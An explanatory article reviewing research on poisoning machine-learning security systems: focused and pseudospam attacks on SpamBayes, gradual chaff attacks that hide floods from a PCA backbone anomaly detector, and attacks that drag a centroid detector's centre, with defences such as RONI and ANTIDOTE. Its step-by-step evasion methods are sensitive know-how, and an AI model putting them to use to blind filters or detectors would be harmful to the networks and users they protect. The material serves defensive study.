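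The contractor may be able to guess much of the text, because bids often follow a common template. The names most specific to the bid are the easiest to poison, because they have rarely appeared in earlier mail. The attack emails can be as short as ordinary messages, and the contractor can disguise their purpose by adding unrelated words without weakening the effect on the targeted words.

### How much of the email the attacker has to guess

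Nelson and colleagues chose 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and attacked each one separately. SpamBayes trained on a clean inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam, plus the attack emails. To simulate partial knowledge, the attacker guessed each word of the target with a fixed probability. Each attack email carried the header of a randomly chosen real spam.

When the attacker sent 300 attack emails and had a 30% chance of guessing each word in the target email, SpamBayes changed its classification of 60% of the targets. With 100 attack emails and a 50% chance, it misclassified 32%. Partial guesses work because the spam scores of the guessed words rise much more than those of the missed words fall.

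The size of the larger attack is uncertain. Nelson and colleagues described 300 emails as 16% of the 5,000 original training messages, but 300 is 6%. Either number could be wrong, because their list of attack sizes, from 2% to 50% in steps of two percentage points, includes both 6% (300 emails) and 16% (800 emails). Barreno repeated the statement for an inbox of 10,000, where 300 emails would be 3%. Nelson's dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), reruns these experiments but omits the statement and gives no other number.

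Barreno reported that SpamBayes misclassified nearly 100% of targets when the attacker sent 100 emails to an inbox of 5,000 and knew half the words. Nelson reported over 90% with 101 emails and an inbox of 10,000. Nelson noted that, unlike in the 2008 test, the attacker knew a fixed half of the words instead of guessing each with 50% probability, and every target had more than 100 tokens.

Fixing the share of guessed words at half should matter little for targets this long. If an attacker has a 50% chance of guessing each of 100 words, the number guessed will be between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time. If these two changes explain the whole difference, short emails must have resisted the attack much better than long ones. A formal bid is probably long enough for the higher figure to apply. However, in their 2010 journal paper, Barreno and colleagues kept the 50% chance per word, averaged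 over 200 targets, and described the effect as comparable to the Usenet dictionary attack's.

These figures count "unsure" as a misclassification, but a customer expecting a bid might look through the unsure folder. In a smaller test, the attack emails made up 1% of an inbox of about 1,000 messages. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words moved 65% of the targets to unsure but only 5% to spam. Guessing 90% of the words moved 79% to spam. To hide a bid completely with so few emails, the contractor would need to know most of its text.

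Nelson also printed four real emails, dated 2006 to 2010, that looked like dictionary or focused attacks. One had the subject "commodious delouse corpsman" and a body of similarly rare words, with no advertisement. Nelson thought some of these might well be attacks, but had not seen enough such emails to poison a large commercial filter such as Gmail's.

### Getting spam accepted by training the filter on harmless mail

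The dictionary and focused attacks assume that the filter learns the attacker's emails as spam. The follow-up chapter *Misleading Learners* (Nelson and colleagues, 2009) added an attack that gets later spam into the inbox. In his dissertation, Nelson calls it the pseudospam attack and assumes instead that the filter learns the attacker's emails as ham.

A pseudospam email combines a harmless body, perhaps copied from a newspaper or a book, with the kind of header the spammer's advertisements will have. After SpamBayes trains on enough of these emails as ham, the header becomes evidence of legitimate mail, and a later advertisement with the same header is more likely to get through.

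Nelson argued that some users would not consider a harmless, non-commercial message offensive enough to mark as spam, and that others might not correct the filter's mistakes before it retrained. Nelson conceded that this assumption was less convincing than the one behind the other two attacks.

To test the attack, Nelson took the header of a randomly chosen spam and attached it to the bodies of legitimate emails. Before the attack, SpamBayes misclassified about 10% of the spam with the target header, counting unsure verdicts. When attack emails made up 1% of a training set of about 10,000, it misclassified more than 80%, and the rate approached 90% before they reached 10%. (The dissertation equates 1% with "a few hundred" emails, but 1% of 10,000 is 100.)

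The attack had little effect on other mail, because other spam usually has different headers. This makes the attack hard to notice, but a spammer who switched to different servers and sender addresses would lose much of the benefit. Users who marked the later advertisements as spam would also gradually make the filter treat the header as a sign of spam again.

Nelson also tried training SpamBayes on the pseudospam emails as spam, as would happen if they failed to fool the user. Surprisingly, this too helped spammers a little. As the number of attack emails grew, SpamBayes misclassified more of the ordinary spam, up to nearly 15%. The attack emails may have diluted the evidence from real spam words, an effect Graham-Cumming had exploited with one-word messages.

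This version caused no substantial harm to legitimate mail, even though SpamBayes was learning legitimate text as spam. The dictionary attack is more powerful partly because it can include a given word in every attack email. A word that occurs in 2% of legitimate emails would occur in about 20 of 1,000 pseudospam emails, but could occur in all 1,000 dictionary emails.

### Moving the cutoffs between ham and spam

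Nelson and colleagues tested two defences in 2008. They described the experiments as preliminary, but in their conclusion they called both defences "successful".

The dynamic threshold defence accepts the poisoned token scores and changes the cutoffs between ham, unsure and spam. A dictionary attack raises the scores of legitimate messages, but it also tends to raise the scores of spam. If spam still scores higher than ham, new cutoffs might separate them again. The defence works as follows:

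1. Split the training messages in half and train a filter on one half.
2. Use that filter to score the messages in the other half.
3. For each possible cutoff t, calculate

   g(t) = spam scoring below t ÷ (spam scoring below t + ham scoring above t)

4. Set the cutoff between ham and unsure where g is 0.05, and the cutoff between unsure and spam where g is 0.95. (Nelson and colleagues also tried 0.10 and 0.90.)

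The formula gives spam's share of the messages on the wrong side of a cutoff. At the upper cutoff, 19 spam messages score below it for each legitimate message that scores above it.

Under the dictionary attacks, this defence kept all ham out of the spam folder and marked only a moderate amount as unsure. But it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack emails were only 1% of the training messages. This can happen because the formula fixes only the ratio between the two kinds of error. If the attack leaves 50 ham emails above the upper cutoff, 950 spam emails have to fall below it.

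"Successful" overstates this result, because the user no longer loses legitimate mail in the spam folder but has to look for some of it among nearly all the spam. Nelson and colleagues wrote that the defence "failed to adequately separate ham and spam". In his dissertation, Nelson attributes the study of both defences to a master's thesis by Udam Saini, one of the 2008 co-authors. He notes that moving the thresholds reduced false positives but increased false negatives, and he reports new experiments only for the other defence.

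Dynamic thresholds would probably do little against a focused attack. The attack barely changes the scores of other mail, so the cutoffs would stay about where they were and the target would still score too high.

### Rejecting messages that make the filter worse

The other defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tries to keep harmful messages out of the training data. For each new message, it trains one filter with the message and one without it, then compares how they classify mail with known labels. If adding the message causes too many extra errors, RONI discards it.

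In the 2008 test, Nelson and colleagues drew 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the inbox. They repeated this five times for each message they tested and averaged the change in errors. They tested 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, repeating each variant 15 times.

Each dictionary email reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. Any limit between these values would have caught every dictionary email without rejecting any of the ordinary spam.

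The tiny training sets make the effect of one message visible, since adding it to 20 others changes the filter far more than adding it to 10,000. They also make ordinary messages look harmful. A single ordinary spam could stop the filter from correctly classifying 4.4 of the roughly 25 legitimate emails that made up half the test. The gap between 4.4 and 6.8 was encouraging but narrow, and a larger sample of ordinary mail might have closed it. The experiment also did not check whether RONI would reject legitimate mail.

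RONI failed to distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary ones. It can only detect damage to the messages in its validation set, and the target of a focused attack has not arrived yet. In the contractor's case, the spam raises the scores of the rival's company and staff names, but if no earlier email mentions them, the filter makes no more errors on the validation set.

### What the larger tests of RONI found

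Barreno et al. and Nelson both reported a larger test of RONI in 2010. It used a pool of about 1,000 messages, and each trial used three pairs of training and validation sets with 100 messages in each set. RONI measured the effect of 50 known messages to establish how much change was normal. It rejected a new message if the change in correct verdicts on either ham or spam was more than three standard deviations below the median for the known messages.

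RONI again caught every dictionary email, each of which had an effect more than five standard deviations from the median. Unlike before, it also rejected some ordinary mail: 2.8% of ham and 3.1% of spam. The table shows how much legitimate mail SpamBayes still classified as ham. Attack emails made up 1% of the training messages, and the rows for focused attacks count only the targets.

| Attack | Classified as ham without RONI | Classified as ham with RONI |
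|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% |
| Dictionary, Aspell word list | 66% | 95% |
| Dictionary, Usenet word list | 47% | 95% |
| Dictionary, every possible word | 4.6% | 95% |
| Focused, 10% of words guessed | 78% | 79% |
| Focused, 30% guessed | 30% | 36% |
| Focused, 50% guessed | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused, 90% guessed | 0% | 20% |
| Focused, all words guessed | 0% | 21% |

Without an attack, RONI lowered the share of legitimate mail that SpamBayes classified correctly from 97% to 95%. That nearly doubled the errors on legitimate mail, though most of the extra ones were unsure verdicts. The share of spam classified correctly rose from 80% to 87%, apparently because training on some ordinary messages makes the filter less accurate.

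Against focused attacks, RONI removed 7% of the attack emails when the attacker guessed a tenth of the target email's words and 25% when the attacker guessed all of them. An attack email with more correct guesses overlaps more with other legitimate mail, so it does more damage that RONI can detect. SpamBayes still failed to classify about four-fifths of the targets as ham when the attacker guessed at least half of the words.

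Neither publication reports a test of RONI against pseudospam. RONI would probably have the same difficulty with it, because the attack affects only mail with the spammer's header, and the validation sets may contain no such mail.

RONI can fairly be called "successful" against the dictionary attacks in these tests. *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a chapter on SpamBayes in the book *Adversarial Machine Learning*, still calls the defences "effective", while acknowledging trade-offs. Neither word would be accurate for focused attacks. Nelson and colleagues said in 2008 that defending against them remained an open problem.

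### What RONI needs and costs

RONI needs reasonably clean mail to start from. If 1% of an inbox were already dictionary emails, a random sample of 100 training messages would contain at least one of them about 63% of the time. Adding another to that sample would do less further damage, so it could be harder to detect. The experiments avoided this problem by starting with a clean inbox.

Nelson considered a simpler defence, which would exclude very long messages from training. Fewer than 1% of the legitimate emails in the collection had more than 5,000 tokens, so a size limit would exclude few of them, although the collection's organisers had removed many attachments. Nelson noted that an attacker might respond by dividing the dictionary among many emails. The attacker could also choose the words better. A list of the 25,000 most common Usenet words, about a quarter the length of the Aspell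 list, still made SpamBayes misclassify 19% of ham when attack emails made up 1% of the training messages, compared with 18% for Aspell.

Shorter emails might also weaken RONI, because RONI judges each message separately and each one would do less damage. Chung and Mok had similarly defeated a limit on individual worm signatures with many signatures that each blocked a little traffic. The 2010 tests used whole word lists, so they do not show how RONI would handle lists split across shorter emails.

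The computation is a more immediate obstacle. According to Barreno and colleagues, checking one message meant adding it to five small classifiers and testing each on 100 messages. Checking 10,000 new messages would therefore require five million classifications. Their experiments took about a hundred times as long as ordinary training, though they had not optimised the program or run the checks in parallel.

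RONI may also make retraining less useful by slowing the filter's learning of new spam. When spammers invent a kind of message that resembles legitimate mail, the first examples may cause errors on the validation set, and RONI could reject them even though the user has labelled them correctly. Barreno and colleagues did not measure this effect, and they left open whether the protection outweighs the drawbacks in practice.

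## Hiding a flood from a backbone anomaly detector based on principal components

Anomaly detectors train on unlabelled traffic, which may include an attacker's. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) showed how an attacker could use this to hide a denial-of-service attack from a detector on an Internet provider's backbone. Such an attack floods its target with traffic to overwhelm it. For a week beforehand, the attacker sends chaff (junk traffic) along the flood's route, and the detector learns to treat large swings on that route as normal.

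### How the detector separates normal from unusual traffic

*Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, 2004) introduced the detector. A backbone connects a small number of sites where customers' traffic enters and leaves. Traffic from one site to another crosses one or more links, and a flood adds the same amount of traffic to every link on its route.

Measuring each route separately would have revealed most floods, but it required detailed records from every customer connection, which many providers could not afford. Their routers already counted the total traffic on each link, but a flood is hard to see in these totals because each link carries the traffic of many routes.

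Lakhina and colleagues looked for floods in all the link totals at once. They used data from Sprint's European backbone, which had 49 links, and from Abilene, a network for American universities, which had 41. For every ten-minute interval they had one total per link, so each interval was a point in a space with 49 or 41 dimensions.

Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, mostly with the time of day. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such shared patterns. After subtracting each link's average, it finds the direction in which the measurements vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. If each row of a matrix Y holds the adjusted measurements for one time interval, the first component is the unit vector v that maximizes ‖Yv‖.

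Three or four components captured the vast majority of the variance in both networks. The detector keeps the first four as its model of normal traffic and treats everything else as the residual. If y holds the current measurements minus their averages, and the columns of P are the components kept, then

residual r = y − PPᵀy

and the detector raises an alarm when the squared length of the residual, ‖r‖², exceeds a threshold δ².

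The threshold depends on how much the residual normally varies. Let λ be the variance along each component that the detector does not keep, and let φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ be the sums of λ, λ² and λ³ over those components. Then

δ² = φ₁ × [1 + c√(2φ₂h²) ÷ φ₁ + φ₂h(h − 1) ÷ φ₁²]^(1/h), with h = 1 − 2φ₁φ₃ ÷ (3φ₂²)

Here c sets the false alarm rate. For one false alarm in 1,000 intervals, c is 3.09, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 0.1% of the time. This threshold, called the Q-statistic, assumes that normal traffic follows a normal distribution.

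Lakhina and colleagues tested the detector at this setting on three weeks of data. To find out which intervals contained real anomalies, they used two methods to analyse the traffic on each route separately. Judged by one of these methods, the detector caught 21 of 26 large spikes and raised false alarms in 11 of 2,998 other intervals.

A spike of a given size is harder to detect on a route whose traffic varies a lot. The principal components point mostly along such routes, so less of the spike ends up in the residual. An attacker who can make a route's traffic vary more can therefore hide a flood there.

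### The attack on two links

Suppose a network has two links with independent traffic. The variance is 100 on link A and 10 on link B, and the detector keeps one component. That component points along A, so the residual contains only the traffic on B. For a one-dimensional residual, the formula sets the threshold at about 11.2 times B's normal variance, or 112. A spike of 20 units on B has a squared residual of 400 and raises an alarm.

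The attacker now sends chaff over B that adds a variance of 120. This raises B's variance to 130, above A's, so the component points along B after the next retraining.

| | Before the chaff | After the chaff |
|---|---|---|
| Variance on A and B | 100 and 10 | 100 and 130 |
| Component kept | A | B |
| Alarm threshold | 112 | 1,116 |
| Squared residual of a 20-unit spike on B | 400 | 0 |
| Result | Alarm | No alarm |

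After the attack, no spike on B can raise an alarm, however large. The detector had the same blind spot on A before the attack, and the chaff moved it to B, the link the attacker wants to flood. The attacker can stop sending chaff before the flood because the detector keeps the poisoned component until it next retrains.

The change is abrupt here because the links are independent. On a real backbone the links share traffic, so chaff gradually turns the components towards the target route. Part of a flood still reaches the residual, but it takes a larger flood to raise an alarm.

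### Three levels of knowledge

Rubinstein and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls customers' machines or a router at the site where the flood will enter the backbone. The attacker can add traffic but cannot delay or remove other people's traffic or falsify the routers' counts. The detector retrains every week on the previous week's traffic, after discarding the intervals that raised an alarm.

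They compared three attackers:

- The *uninformed* attacker knows nothing about the traffic. In each interval, this attacker decides at random whether to send a fixed amount of chaff.
- The *locally informed* attacker can see the current traffic on the link where the chaff enters. This attacker sends chaff only when that traffic is above a chosen level, usually its average, and sends more the further above it is. The amount is (traffic − average)^θ, where θ sets the strength of the attack.
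- The *globally informed* attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can send chaff anywhere in the network. Rubinstein and colleagues considered this unrealistic and used it to estimate how bad the attack could get.

In the two-link example, chaff that is independent of B's traffic needs a variance of more than 90 to raise B's variance above A's. Chaff that rises and falls exactly in step with B's traffic needs a variance of only about 47, because the standard deviations add directly (3.2 + 6.8 = 10). The locally informed attacker gets some of this benefit by adding chaff at traffic peaks.

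Rubinstein and colleagues treated the globally informed attacker's choice of chaff as an optimisation problem. The solution put all the chaff on the target route, although one might expect chaff to work better on a very busy route that dominates the components and shares some links with the target. To solve the problem, they had to assume that the main components all have equal variance, which they acknowledged is not true of real traffic.

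### What one week of chaff achieved

The experiments used Abilene traffic recorded between March and September 2004. By then the network had 12 sites and therefore 144 routes (counting traffic that enters and leaves at the same site). Each week contained 2,016 five-minute intervals. Rubinstein and colleagues trained the detector on week 20 with chaff added and tested it on week 21. They chose these weeks because the detector missed the fewest attacks in them.

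They simulated a flood on every route in every interval of the test week, about 290,000 floods. Each flood set the route's traffic to 1.5 times the cutoff above which Lakhina and colleagues had considered a spike on Abilene important to detect. The table gives the average share of floods that the detector missed. The increase in traffic is the average for the links along the poisoned route.

| Attacker | Increase in traffic during training | Floods missed |
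|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.67% |
| Locally informed | 10% | 28% |
| Globally informed | 10% | 38% |
| Globally informed | 30% | About 90% |

The uninformed attacker was the least successful. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, an earlier abstract by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), reported a slightly smaller effect for the locally informed attacker. There, adding 4% more traffic raised the share of missed floods from 4% to 8%, and adding 10% raised it to 24%.

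A 10% increase is measured against all the traffic on the affected links, so it can be a large increase for a single route. If a link carries ten routes with equal traffic, raising its total by 10% through one route means doubling that route's traffic. An operator who looked at that route alone would probably notice, but operators usually don't have measurements for each route, which is why the detector exists. Rubinstein and colleagues thought a 30% increase would probably expose the attacker.

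They also argued that an attacker with a 28% chance of success could try again. This is less convincing, because each failed attempt raises an alarm and may lead the operator to investigate. The 28% is also an average over all routes, so on a route where the chaff worked badly, most retries would fail too.

Changing the alarm threshold does not restore the detector's performance. A lower threshold catches more floods but causes more false alarms, so Rubinstein and colleagues compared the detection and false alarm rates at every possible threshold. With 10% locally informed chaff, the trade-off was much worse than without chaff. With 20%, the detector did little better on average than one that raised alarms at random.

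Rubinstein and colleagues reported in 2008 that keeping more components did not help either. The two-link example suggests why, since a detector that kept both components would leave no residual and could never raise an alarm. In general, each additional component broadens the model of normal traffic, so the model can fit the chaff while the detector still misses the same part of the flood.

### Adding chaff slowly over several weeks

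A sudden burst of chaff may itself raise alarms, and the detector discards the flagged intervals before it retrains. The *boiling frog* attack avoids this by starting with a little chaff and sending more each week. The name comes from the folk tale that a frog will stay in water that heats up slowly enough.

Suppose the detector trains on clean traffic in week 1. In week 2 the attacker adds so little chaff that few intervals raise an alarm, and the detector retrains on the intervals that don't. It now accepts slightly larger swings on the target route, so when the attacker adds more chaff in week 3, it accepts most of that too. The detector retrains from scratch each week and keeps no old data, but it uses the previous week's model to filter the new training data. Nelson compares this to gradually displacing the learned centre of a simpler detector.

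Rubinstein and colleagues tested schedules that raised the average traffic on the affected links by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% each week. The detector missed 50% of floods after three weeks at 5% a week, and more than 70% at 15%. It discarded only about 5% of the chaff each week under the three slower schedules. It discarded a larger share at first under the fastest, but this fell to about the same level after a month.

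According to the abstract of *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009), the boiling frog attack "significantly" reduces the volume of chaff. That may be true of the increase from one week to the next, but it is doubtful for the total. A one-week attack needed about 18% more traffic to make the detector miss half of the floods. With 5% growth per week, traffic is about 5%, 10% and 16% above normal in the first three weeks, which adds up to 31% of a normal week's traffic. (Nelson's dissertation instead applies the growth rate to the chaff, in which case the total would depend on how much the attacker sends in the first week.) The clearer advantage is that traffic never grows by more than 5% from one week to the next.

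The two attacks are also hard to compare because the boiling frog tests used simulated traffic. Rubinstein and colleagues fitted daily and weekly cycles to the real traffic of week 20, added random noise and occasional anomalies, and generated many weeks with the same underlying pattern. They simulated traffic because the real traffic changed so much over the six months that the detector did not work consistently from week to week.

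They argued that steady traffic should be an easy case for the detector, so its failure there was strong evidence against it. But steady traffic also helps the attacker, because no other changes interfere with the slow increase in chaff. On a real network, a shift in ordinary traffic could hide the chaff or undo its effect on the components.

### Replacing variance with a measure that ignores extremes

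PCA is easy to poison because extreme values have a large effect on variance. For example, the measurements −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 have a standard deviation of about 1.6, and changing the last one to 100 raises it to about 45.

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is much less sensitive. It is the median of the values' distances from their own median, and it equals 1 for both sets of five numbers. An attacker has to control half of the data to move the MAD as far as they like, and no measure of spread requires a larger share.

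Rubinstein and colleagues built their defence, also called ANTIDOTE, on the MAD. It chooses its components with PCA-GRID, an existing algorithm by Croux and colleagues, which works as follows:

1. Centre the data on the point with the smallest total distance to all the measurements. This point plays the role of a median in many dimensions.
2. Start with the direction of one link. Try turning it by various angles towards or away from each link's direction, and keep the version along which the data have the largest MAD.
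3. Repeat this with smaller and smaller angles.
4. Remove the variation along the chosen direction from the data, and search for the next component in the same way.

The search gives only an approximate answer, because there is generally no efficient way to find the exact direction with the largest MAD.

In the two-link example, an attacker could add 120 to B's variance by sending 36.5 units of chaff over B in a random tenth of the intervals, which is enough to make B the main component under ordinary PCA. But B's median absolute deviation (MAD), multiplied by 1.48 to make it comparable with a standard deviation, rises only from 3.2 to about 3.6, while A's is 10. A component chosen using the MAD therefore stays close to A, and nearly all of a spike on B still appears in the residual.

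The MAD does not stop every kind of chaff. If the attacker sends 22 units in half of the intervals, the added variance is about the same, but B's spread measured by the MAD rises to about 16. ANTIDOTE would then choose B as well. This attack uses an average of 11 units of chaff per interval instead of 3.7, so here the defence at least makes the attacker send about three times as much.

ANTIDOTE also needed a new alarm threshold. The residuals contained more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, and with PCA-GRID the Q-statistic came out so low that too much normal traffic would have raised alarms. Rubinstein and colleagues instead fitted a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values, to the squared residuals:

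threshold = m + b × ln(1 ÷ 2β)

Here m is the median of the squared residuals, b measures their spread using the MAD, and β is the share of normal intervals that should exceed the threshold. For β = 0.1%, the logarithm is 6.2. Since extreme values have little effect on m and b, an attacker cannot easily raise the threshold with a few large bursts.

### How well ANTIDOTE worked

With 10% locally informed chaff, the trade-off between catching floods and avoiding false alarms worsened only slightly for ANTIDOTE but greatly for the original detector. ANTIDOTE protected nearly all of the 144 routes and rejected a larger share of the poisoned training data. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) describes the gain as a significantly lower false positive rate under poisoning. The attacker aims to cause false negatives, but an operator who lowers the threshold to catch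 the hidden floods will get more false alarms.

The two detectors performed about equally well on clean traffic, and Nelson describes ANTIDOTE's loss of accuracy as insignificant. The comparison was demanding for ANTIDOTE because Rubinstein and colleagues had picked the weeks in which the original detector did best.

Nelson also measured, for 24 different weeks, how much of a change in traffic on each route reached the residual. With ordinary PCA, very little of a change on the two routes between Chicago and Los Angeles reached it, so a flood there might have escaped detection even without poisoning. PCA-GRID did not have this weakness. Both methods were moderately weak for traffic that entered and left the network at Washington.

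The chaff in these tests came from the same three schemes, all designed to raise variance. An attacker who knew about ANTIDOTE would try to raise the MAD instead, for example by sending smaller amounts of chaff more often. The tests therefore show that ANTIDOTE resists attacks designed for ordinary PCA, but not whether it would resist an attack designed for ANTIDOTE itself.

### How fragile the detector was without an attacker

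Other researchers had already found the original detector hard to use. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues, in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2007), examined a week of traffic from Abilene and from Géant, a European network. They found that keeping slightly more or fewer components could greatly change the number of false alarms. The results also depended on how they grouped the traffic before measuring it. They concluded that making the detector work well in practice would require more robust methods than anyone had proposed.

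Ringberg and colleagues reported that a single large anomaly could "pollute" the detector's model of normal traffic. Nelson gives routing outages as an example. When a link fails, traffic moves to other links, and the sudden change can add enough variance to distort the principal components. In the poisoning attack, the attacker causes the same kind of distortion deliberately by sending chaff along a chosen route, in amounts small enough to avoid notice.

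Brauckhoff, Salamatian and May (2009), in *Applying PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, attributed much of the trouble to correlation over time. Ordinary PCA treats each interval as unrelated to the one before, although traffic at 10:05 is usually close to traffic at 10:00. Detection improved significantly when they accounted for this correlation.

Rubinstein and colleagues compared the same detector on the same traffic with and without chaff, so the rise from 3.67% to 28% must come from the chaff rather than from this fragility. But the fragility does limit how far the figures apply to real networks. The 3.67% comes from the detector's best weeks, and in other weeks more floods might have got through without any preparation by the attacker. Operators might also not have relied on a detector they could not keep working from week to week.

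Outages and chaff distort the components in the same way, so a robust method might help with both. Nelson thought ANTIDOTE could conceivably also cope better with routing outages, but did not test this. He also left open whether the improved detector of Brauckhoff and colleagues would resist poisoning.

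## How far an attacker can move a detector's idea of normal

Researchers worked out the best possible attack on a simpler anomaly detector than the one based on principal components, and proved how far the attack could shift the detector's model of normal data.

A centroid detector turns each request or message into a point, using measurements such as how often each byte occurs. It takes the mean of its training points (the centroid) as the centre of normal traffic and raises an alarm at any point more than a distance r from it. The detector keeps updating the centre with new points it accepts, so an attacker can move the centre by sending points within that distance.

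*Bounding an Attack's Complexity for a Simple Learning Model* (Nelson and Joseph, 2006) found that when a detector keeps all its past data, the number of points an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance the detector's centre has to move. *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) showed that the attacker needs far fewer points if the detector forgets old data. Kloft and Laskov's longer version, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), adds a limit on false alarms and more experiments.

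### The best attack on a moving centre

To make the detector accept a malicious request that lies D radii beyond the boundary, the attacker has to move the centre D radii towards it. Training points farther from the centre move it more, but the detector ignores points outside the boundary, and only movement towards the request helps. The best training point therefore lies exactly on the boundary, in the direction of the request. Once the centre has moved, the attacker places the next point on the new boundary, slightly farther out.

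If the detector starts with n points and keeps everything, the attack proceeds as follows:

1. The first attack point becomes one of n + 1 points, so it moves the mean by r/(n + 1).
2. The second moves it by r/(n + 2), the third by r/(n + 3), and so on. After i attack points, the shift in radii is D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i).
3. This sum is at most ln(1 + i/n), so the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points.

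A detector that forgets can instead give every new point the same weight, 1/n. Its update rule is

new centre = old centre + (new point − old centre) ÷ n

Each attack point now moves the centre by r/n, however many came before it, and a shift of D radii takes nD points. For n = 1,000, the two formulas give:

| Shift in radii | Points needed if the detector keeps everything | Points needed at a fixed weight |
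|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

These figures assume that the attacker sends all the traffic during the attack and always knows where the centre is.

### Why detectors forget

Normal traffic changes with the time of day and the software people use, and a detector that keeps every request adapts ever more slowly. If it has stored a million requests when normal traffic moves by half a radius, it needs another million to move its centre half of that distance. A detector that gives each new request a fixed weight of 1/1,000 needs about 690.

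An attacker benefits from this speed too, because the update rule treats a planted point like any other. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large n as a compromise. Doubling n doubles the number of attack points needed, but also doubles the time the detector takes to adapt to a real change.

They also asked whether it matters which old data the detector discards. The fixed-weight rule in effect removes a point at the centre each time. Other detectors store n actual points and replace one of them:

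new centre = old centre + (new point − discarded point) ÷ n

Discarding a random point gives the attacker the same progress on average. Kloft and Laskov consider discarding the oldest point essentially equivalent, but under their update rule it appears to be worse for the defender. The first points discarded come from the original traffic, so they lie further and further behind the moving centre, and each replacement moves the centre more than the last. With n = 1,000, the first 1,000 attack points would move it by about 1.7 radii instead of 1.

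Discarding the stored point nearest to the new one looks safer, because replacing a point with a similar one barely moves the mean. The attacker's best response is to find, for each stored point, the spot farthest in the desired direction that is still closer to that point than to any other. The attacker then uses the spot that moves the mean farthest in that direction.

Kloft and Laskov simulated this attack on 100 random points, adding 500 attack points and varying the number of measurements per point from 2 to 100. The centre moved at a steady rate in every case. With few measurements per point, it moved about as little in total as if the detector had kept every point, but with many it moved about as far as under the fixed-weight rule, or farther. When points have many measurements, even nearest neighbours lie far apart, so replacing one still moves the centre a long way.

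### When the attacker sends only part of the traffic

Legitimate traffic usually continues during an attack and pulls the centre back. Let ν be the attacker's share of the training points. Under the fixed-weight rule, each attack point moves the centre forward by 1/n of a radius. If the centre has already moved D radii, each legitimate point pulls it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the centre settles at

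D = ν ÷ (1 − ν)

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most 0.053 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. The limit rises to 0.25 radii with 20% of the traffic and to one radius with 50%. Moving the centre by three radii would take 75%. Moving it by D radii takes a share of at least D/(1 + D), which has the same form as Kearns and Li's limit for learners in general.

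Kloft and Laskov also calculated how quickly the centre approaches this limit. After i points from all senders, the average shift is

D = [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i] × ν ÷ (1 − ν)

With n = 1,000 and an attacker who sends 5% of the points, the centre moves half of the possible distance after about 730 points, about 36 of which come from the attacker. The limit protects the detector by keeping the shift small, but it does not make the attack slow.

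Kloft and Laskov call this a much stronger guarantee than the exponential one for a detector that keeps everything. The comparison is uneven because the exponential result allows the attacker to send all the traffic. If the attacker were limited to the same share of traffic, a detector that kept everything could be moved no further than this one, and the attacker would approach that limit more slowly.

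The ceiling applies to the average position of the centre. Several attack points may arrive close together by chance and push the centre a little further for a while. Kloft and Laskov proved that this variation disappears as n and the number of updates grow. Their simulation with n = 100,000 and a 5% share followed the predicted curve.

### Capping false alarms

The calculation assumes that the detector always learns from legitimate traffic. In practice, when the centre moves, some legitimate points on the far side fall outside the boundary. The detector classifies them as attacks and stops learning from them, so they no longer pull the centre back. If this happens to enough legitimate points, the attacker can move the centre quickly.

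To prevent this, Kloft and Laskov proposed monitoring the false positive rate. If it exceeds a limit α, the detector returns to a safe earlier state and temporarily stops updating. Assuming that legitimate traffic spreads symmetrically around its centre, they proved that the average shift is then at most

D = (ν + α(1 − ν)) ÷ ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For a 5% share and a false positive limit of 0.5%, this raises the ceiling only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii. The defence works even if the attack never triggers the limit, because nearly all legitimate traffic still pulls the centre back as long as the false positive rate stays below α.

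A real change in traffic also causes false positives, so the cap could stop the detector from updating just when it needs to adapt, a drawback the proof doesn't account for. An attacker might even trigger the cap on purpose to keep the detector out of date.

The operator also has to measure the false positive rate before the detector learns from the data. Kloft and Laskov suggested holding back new training data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough for a reliable estimate. They did not explain how the operator would know which alarms were false.

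### Tests on real web requests

Kloft and Laskov tested their results on 2,950 normal requests to a web server at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They used Metasploit, a tool for testing computer security, to generate 69 attacks of 20 types, and made them resemble normal requests in everything but the malicious content. The detector represented each request by the three-byte strings it contained, adjusted for length. They set the detector's radius so that it would wrongly flag 0.1% of normal requests.

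In the first test, the attacker controlled all the traffic. The detector stored 250 requests and discarded the stored request nearest to each new one. For all 20 exploits, the attacker succeeded after sending at most about 88 requests, or 35% of the number stored. The centre moved about half as fast as under the fixed-weight rule. Kloft and Laskov attributed the slower movement to the approximations needed to carry out the attack on real data.

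They then used 1,000 training requests to measure how far each exploit lay beyond the boundary and what share of the traffic an attacker would have to send to hide it. The table shows four of the 20 exploits. The two columns of point counts come from applying the earlier formulas to an attacker who sends all the traffic.

| Exploit | Radii beyond the boundary | Points needed at a fixed weight | Points needed if the detector keeps everything | Share of traffic needed |
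|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin | 0.058 | 58 | 60 | 5.5% |
| PHP Include | 0.097 | 97 | 102 | 8.8% |
| eDirectory Host | 0.153 | 153 | 165 | 13.2% |
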